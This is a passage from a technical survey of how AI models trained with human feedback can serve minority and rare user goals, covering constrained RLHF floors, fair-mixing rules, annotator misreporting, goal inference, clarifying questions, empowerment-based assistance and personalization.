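
Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, let the developer set a minimum for one group and do as well as possible for the target population above it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \ge J_{\min}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target population's reward, $r_2$ is the protected group's, and $J_{\min}$ is the floor. In the 90/10 example, a floor of 0.3 for the minority produces the 70/30 split that the dial could not produce, with an average of 0.66. Each further 0.1 increase in the minority's floor lowers the average by 0.08.

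The best policy has the usual form, with $r_1 + \lambda r_2$ as the reward, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the protected group. The program raises $\lambda$ until the group's estimated reward reaches the floor. That estimate may be too high, so a cautious version of the algorithm adds a safety margin to the floor. At a confidence level the developer chooses, either the group's true reward meets the original floor or the program stops and reports that it can't certify a solution. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

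The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that the program can calculate exact averages over a finite set of responses. It applies to the average over prompts, so the group could still get poor answers on some topics. An absolute floor also needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons can't provide. Latham and Moharrami point out that a developer can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy.

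The paper's main experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons labelled for safety and helpfulness, with helpfulness standing in for the protected group. The floor was 70% of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness score to the highest achievable score. The trained policy fell 0.0006 short of the floor on the training data but met it on the test data, and its safety score also rose. The scores came from the same learned rewards that guided training, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can hit a target but not that real people would be better off.

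Floors can also guide data collection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers a developer with a fixed budget of questions to ask people. A model answers other questions for them, and a person's utility falls as its errors on those questions increase. The paper proves that if groups don't overlap and the budget is large enough to meet every group's floor, some weighting of people's utilities leads to a plan that meets the floors with the highest possible average utility.

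### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Group DRO controls only the largest loss, so a group with a lower loss can still be far from the best it could get. Brodkey and colleagues instead compare every group with its own best fixed mix of responses. With unlimited data, they guarantee that this mix would give the group at most

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{k}+1}{e^{k}-1}$$

times the utility that the policy gives it, where utilities run from 0 to 1 and $k$ measures how reliably people choose the better response. The factor is 1.08 when $k$ is 1, 2.07 when it is 4 and 5.0 when it is 10. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. No algorithm can guarantee a better factor when the available information about users is unrelated to what they want, but the factor approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response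 that the reference limit allows.

To serve a user, the method needs that user's group memberships. In the 90/10 example, it would then give everyone 1. Without the memberships, it could guarantee something only to the population as a whole. Always giving X would satisfy that guarantee perfectly, even though the minority would get nothing.

In the coffee study, for example, a method that learned one mix for everyone gave higher average utility than serving the four coffees at random, but lower utility for several groups. Its worst-group distortion was therefore higher, at 1.28 compared with 1.12 for random coffee.

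### The argument for putting the worst-off group first

Where none of these methods removes the conflict, the developer has to decide whose utility matters more. The argument for maximizing worst-group performance needs all of these premises:

1. One policy must serve people who want incompatible things, and the assistant can't find out who is asking.
2. The developer can compare how well the policy serves each group.
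3. Any gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss for the others.
4. The groups in the data are the ones that matter morally.
5. People's recorded choices reflect what they want.
6. It is good to serve every group's goal better.

An assistant can often remove the conflict by asking what the user wants. Comparing learned rewards across groups is unreliable for the reasons given in the previous section. The other four premises can be disputed even when the measurements are perfect.

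### How much numbers should count

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study how to divide time or money between options when each person either likes or dislikes each option. Three of their rules give different answers to the 90/10 problem:

| Rule | Share of X | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: maximize the total | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
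| Proportional: maximize the product of everyone's utilities | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Egalitarian: raise the lowest utility first | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian rule counts everyone equally, and someone equally likely to be any of the users would do best under it. It can also favour a minority with more at stake. If Y were worth more than nine times as much to the people who want it as X is to the others, the rule would always choose Y. But when the stakes are equal, it gives even a 49% minority nothing.

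The egalitarian rule makes sense when everyone needs a share of something important, as in Aziz and colleagues' example of a club that must offer its members essential training. But they object that the rule treats a like-minded group exactly as it would treat one person. If a single user in 100,000 wanted Y, the rule would still choose the even mix, and the other 99,999 would lose half their utility. Adding rare goals makes this worse. With one common goal held by 90% of users and 100 incompatible rare ones, the rule serves each goal about 1% of the time, and average utility falls to about 0.01.

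The proportional rule guarantees that if 10% of people have similar preferences, they get an option they like at least 10% of the time. This is a good compromise for a club that meets weekly, because members can attend the meetings that suit them. In a chatbot, the rule has the same weakness as population-proportional alignment, since people who want Y would still get X nine times out of ten.

Two other views make weaker claims than the egalitarian one. Prioritarians give extra but limited weight to people who are worse off. If the developer values each person's utility at its square root, for instance, the best policy gives Y only 1.2% of the time. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, which is the idea behind a floor. But a floor can be impossible to meet when there are too many incompatible goals. One policy can't give four of them 0.3 each, for example.

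### The choice of groups decides the result

Suppose the developer records users' regions, and 10% of people in every region want Y. Always giving X then scores 0.9 in every region, and worst-group training leaves that policy unchanged. If the developer instead labels users by what they want, the same training produces an even mix of X and Y. A third grouping might put 80% of users in a group where everyone wants X, and the other 20% in a group split evenly between X and Y. The smaller group then scores 0.5 under any policy, so always giving X is as good as an even mix by the worst-group standard.

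It also matters whether the same people lose every time. Suppose everyone wants X in nine conversations out of ten and Y in the tenth. Always giving X satisfies each person 90% of the time, while giving X and Y equally often at random satisfies each person 50% of the time. Even a strict egalitarian about people should then choose always giving X. So the case for protection is stronger for the blind man who never wants tables than for the programmer who wants a deliberate bug once.

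The choice of whom to ask has similar effects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) simulated using a small sample of people's judgments to choose a language model. For the US population as a whole, asking 100 white people appeared to lead to better results than asking a representative sample of 100 people, but non-white people were worse off.

### Misreporting to gain weight

Protection can reward people for misstating what they want. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, adapted here to answer formats, Ana likes tables and lists, Ben likes only lists, and Cara likes only prose. The egalitarian rule gives lists half the time and prose half the time, so each person gets a format they like half the time. If Ana claims to like only tables, the rule gives each format a third of the time. Because Ana also likes lists, she now gets a format she likes two-thirds of the time, while Ben and Cara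 each get one only a third of the time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF can reward misreporting too. In the earlier example of two groups that disagreed about A and B, the less consistent group got its way 84% of the time under one choice of zero point, instead of half the time. A group might therefore gain by answering carelessly on purpose, without hiding what it prefers.

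Methods that maximize average welfare are also vulnerable, so this is not an argument for returning to the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single annotator can make one such method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also prove that, with $k$ annotators, any method that never rewards misreporting can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

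One proposed partial remedy is to estimate each annotator's reward weights and take the median for each feature. Under certain assumptions, annotators have less incentive to lie as they answer more questions. But if 90% of annotators share the same weights, the median equals those weights, and the other 10% have no influence.

### Harmful goals, and the strongest cases for protection

An assistant should serve some goals badly. A worst-group objective does not account for harm to other people, so the developer has to exclude harmful goals before training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a method like theirs may learn harmful preferences more effectively if the data contain them.

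If people with harmless and harmful purposes make the same request, excluding the harmful users also excludes the legitimate ones. Suppose one in 100 of the people who want something would use it to hurt someone. Serving all of them does more good than harm only if that injury is less than about 99 times as large as the benefit to each legitimate user. We can't tell whether this condition holds from the group's size or how well it is currently served.

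The best candidates for protection are harmless needs that the same people have every time, where failure is serious and meeting the need causes little loss to others. Suppose 90% of users prefer a table and get a value of 1 from it and 0.8 from plain prose, while the other 10% use screen readers and get 0 from a table and 1 from prose. Always giving prose raises the value for screen reader users from 0 to 1 and lowers the average only from 0.9 to 0.82. A developer can accept that trade without believing that the worst-off group should always come first.

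## Inferring the goal, asking, and keeping options open

In the 90/10 example, the conflict between the two groups disappeared once the assistant knew what each person wanted. This suggests that, instead of changing the training weights, developers could build assistants that adapt to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement" because it helps people with minority preferences without making the service worse for others.

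To test the idea, imagine a shopping assistant that helps people buy cake ingredients. One customer in a thousand is baking for a dog, and chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

### Goals that nobody listed

An assistant that chooses from a fixed list of goals can never choose one that isn't on the list. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, remove the list. In their version of the assistance game, the person has a set of goals written in ordinary language, and the set can change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. For example, a shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "don't buy dairy".

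Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model to do the following:

1. It reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals that the person might have.
2. It compares a sample of pairs of these sets, judging which is likelier given the conversation. A clear result counts as two wins for one set and two losses for the other. If both look likely, each gets one win, and if both look unlikely, each gets one loss.
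3. It drops the sets that have lost too often.
4. It estimates each remaining set's win rate as $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$, where $w$ and $l$ are its wins and losses. It acts on sets with an estimate of at least 85% and a low variance.
5. It chooses an action, such as adding an item to the basket or talking to the person again.

A set that clearly wins three comparisons and loses none passes the 85% threshold. If it has clearly lost one, it needs eight clear wins.

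Ma and colleagues tested this with ten invented shoppers and four invented users of a household robot, all played by a language model. One shopper was allergic to dairy and wanted a vegan carrot cake with cashew frosting. The baseline assistant chose its actions from the whole conversation without keeping track of goals. Human raters gave its shopping baskets an average of 65%, compared with 75% for GOOD and 77% for a simpler version that only prompts the model for the most likely goals. On the robot tasks, the baseline scored 44%, GOOD 63% and the simpler version 62%. Tracking goals took longer. With the same language model, GOOD averaged 14 minutes per robot task and the baseline averaged 4.

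The study didn't score rare goals separately, and its simulated users were given their needs in writing. If the dog owner mentions that the cake is for Biscuit, GOOD can propose "a cake that is safe for a dog" even if no designer listed that goal. But the language model has to generate the goal, and its estimates of what is likely come from its training. If it interprets Biscuit as a child's name, the right goal won't be among those GOOD compares.

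### Acting before the goal is clear

An assistant can also help without settling on one goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, studied a robot arm that people steer with joysticks. Many earlier systems predicted the likeliest goal and helped with that one. Theirs considers every goal on a fixed list and looks for the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

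$$Q(b, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g(x,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then doing whatever is best for $g$. If a cup and a canteen are both in front of the hand, moving forward helps with either. Ten people grasped objects faster and with less joystick input using this method than with an earlier one. They still tended to prefer the earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. One complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own.

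*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to an assistant that also hears instructions. The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and infers the goal from what the person does and says. In a puzzle game with four gems, many of them behind locked doors, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the person's actions. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two. The assistant picks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

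This rule gives a rare goal little protection. Suppose the door leading to both gems is one step farther away, while opening the nearer door makes one gem unreachable. If one person in four wants that gem, the extra step is worthwhile when losing the gem is worse than three extra steps. If one person in a thousand wants it, losing it has to be worse than 999 extra steps.

To save computation, the assistant also ignored any goal with a probability below 2% when choosing how to help. This excluded no goals at the start of these tests, which had at most 12 equally likely goals. But a one-in-a-thousand goal would start below the cutoff. Even if each of the person's actions tripled its odds, the assistant would ignore the goal until after the third action, and by then it might have done something it couldn't undo.

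### When a question is worth its cost

Neither of these assistants asks questions. Their rule assumes that the goal will become clear after the next step anyway, so it gives no value to learning it sooner. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable for joystick control, because people steer continuously and would probably find questions frustrating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

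A simple calculation shows when asking makes sense. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the person has the rare goal. Let $L$ be what they lose if the assistant serves the common goal instead, and $c$ the cost of the question to whoever has to answer it. If the assistant would otherwise serve the common goal and the answer settles the matter, asking raises average utility when

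$$pL > c$$

Suppose a successful task is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.01. Asking is then worthwhile once $p$ is above 1%, so the assistant shouldn't ask everyone about a goal that 0.1% of people have. But each telling action from the earlier example triples the odds of the rare goal, so after three of them $p$ is 2.6% and the assistant should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would need to see seven such actions before the rare goal became more likely than the common one.

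At the rates in that example, an assistant that asks after three actions in a row that suggest the rare goal would question 73% of the people with that goal and only 2.7% of the others. These questions would reduce the value of a task by about 0.03%, averaged over everyone with a common goal.

Higher stakes justify asking sooner. If poisoning the dog is 20 times as bad as failing to get an ordinary cake, the assistant should ask every customer, because $0.001 \times 20$ is greater than 0.01. An open question can also cover many rare goals. If a hundred rare goals, each held by 0.1% of shoppers, together account for 10% of them, asking everyone "Is there anything I should avoid?" loses 0.01 per person and could gain up to 0.1.

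The blind man who never wants tables has to answer only once. Even if only one user in a thousand has a given preference, asking everyone is worthwhile if the answer is useful in more than ten later conversations. The programmer who wants a deliberate bug has to explain herself each time, because the assistant can't infer much from today's answer about what she will want tomorrow.

### Helping without inferring a goal

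Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant to give people more control over their surroundings, whatever their goal is. They measure this control as empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec a \mid s)} I(\vec a;\, s_T \mid s)$$

This is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions $\vec a$ and the state $s_T$ it leads to after $T$ steps. When nothing happens by chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. The assistant's reward is this mutual information times a constant, plus any general reward, such as one for avoiding collisions.

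In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. The table compares this method with assistants that infer the goal.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
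| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures happened when an assistant put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would move the block away.

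Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so they rewarded the copilot for how widely the craft's position varied across ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the extra reward.

Empowerment doesn't depend on how common a goal is, so a rare goal counts as much as any other. But it doesn't protect any particular goal. If a person can reach 1,000 states and the assistant blocks one, empowerment, measured as the natural logarithm of the number of reachable states, falls by only about 0.001. An action that blocks one state and opens two others increases empowerment, even if the person wanted the blocked state.

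*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adapts the idea to larger problems by measuring the influence that people have when they act as they usually do:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, $s^+$ is a later state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The method learns to predict later states with and without the person's action as an input, and rewards the assistant when including the action makes a large difference to the prediction. In grids with five to ten blocks, it did better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In three Overcooked kitchens it scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for the random assistant. All the people in these tests were simulated.

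The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a high value of this objective guarantees people a certain average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, so no goal is rarer than another. It covers the average over goals, so it doesn't guarantee anything for the dog owner in particular. The objective also doesn't count options that people never use, so an assistant trained only with typical shoppers would mostly learn to increase the kinds of control that those shoppers exercise.

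Sometimes people don't want more control. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and wouldn't let it land. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't hinder them. An assistant that fills the dog owner's basket with ingredients for every kind of cake keeps all her options open, but she has to notice for herself that the ingredients include chocolate, which is toxic to dogs.

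### Learning from a person's history

If someone has the same unusual preference every time, an assistant can learn it from past conversations. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalization on the LaMP benchmark. But Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones, both at predicting preferences and in final response quality. Personalized methods also had mixed results for minorities in the PAFO experiments.

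Kang works out when personalization can learn efficiently. The model gives user $i$ the reward

$$R_i(x, a) = \langle \lambda_i, \phi(x, a) \rangle$$

for response $a$ to prompt $x$. The features $\phi$ are the same for everyone, and the weights $\lambda_i$ describe how much user $i$ cares about each. The learner has to discover both. Kang's condition is that the users' weights, taken together, must cover every direction in the space of features that could change somebody's best response. This holds if the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i \lambda_i^\top]$ has full rank, meaning that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

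When the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret never exceeds a fixed limit. When it fails, the total regret of any method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Both results assume that each user's best response beats the next best by some minimum amount. In simulations with ten users and ten features, total regret levelled off early.

The condition can hold and still do little for a rare goal. Dog owners are enough to satisfy the condition even if nobody else cares whether a recipe is safe for dogs. But the fixed limit on regret is roughly proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is now the smallest increase in average loss caused by a model that gives somebody the wrong response. A model that is wrong about one user in a thousand raises the average loss about a thousandth as much as one that is equally wrong about everyone,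 so the limit could be about a million times as high. Learning may be much faster than the limit suggests, and it should be easier when a rare user has an unusual combination of common tastes, because the assistant can then learn the features partly from other people's choices.

Even when a person has revealed a preference, the assistant may not follow it. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built REALPREF, a test with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences designed to be hard to guess from common sense. The users expressed their preferences in four ways, from a plain statement to hints scattered over several conversations. Models followed the preferences less well when users only implied them and when the history contained more unrelated conversation. They did even worse when the unrelated conversation came between the preference and the question.

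The models also had trouble applying a preference to a new situation, such as inferring that someone who prefers cruelty-free cosmetics might want eco-friendly cleaning products. A one-sentence reminder to check the user's past preferences often helped as much as more elaborate methods. For the longest histories, retrieving the five most relevant turns and showing them to the model worked better. Some of the models, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

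If the dog owner mentioned last spring that she bakes for Biscuit, an assistant could retrieve that. But if she usually bakes for her children, her history suggests an ordinary cake, and an assistant that relied on that history would do worse than one that asked.

### What adaptation still needs from training

Evidence about a person can outweigh the low prior probability of a rare goal, but the assistant must have learned to use that evidence. To help the dog owner, it must recognize a hint that makes asking worthwhile, understand her answer, and know which sweeteners are poisonous to dogs. Personalization needs features that distinguish a safe recipe from a dangerous one, and the model learns these from users who care about the difference. Training can teach all of this by giving rare goals extra weight or more practice. It also has to reward asking, which Laidlaw and colleagues argue RLHF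 tends to discourage.

Asking, in turn, makes resampling safer, because an assistant that suspects rare goals too often will ask unnecessary questions instead of failing tasks. In the earlier resampling example, the assistant acted on a rare goal too readily, serving 81 people correctly and 891 wrongly. If a question is 0.01 times as bad as a failed task, asking all 972 people what they wanted would be about as bad as 10 failed tasks and would prevent the 891 failures.

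None of these studies combined resampling with clarifying questions. A developer who tried combining them would need simulated users who, unlike the simulated customers described earlier, leave things out as real people do.
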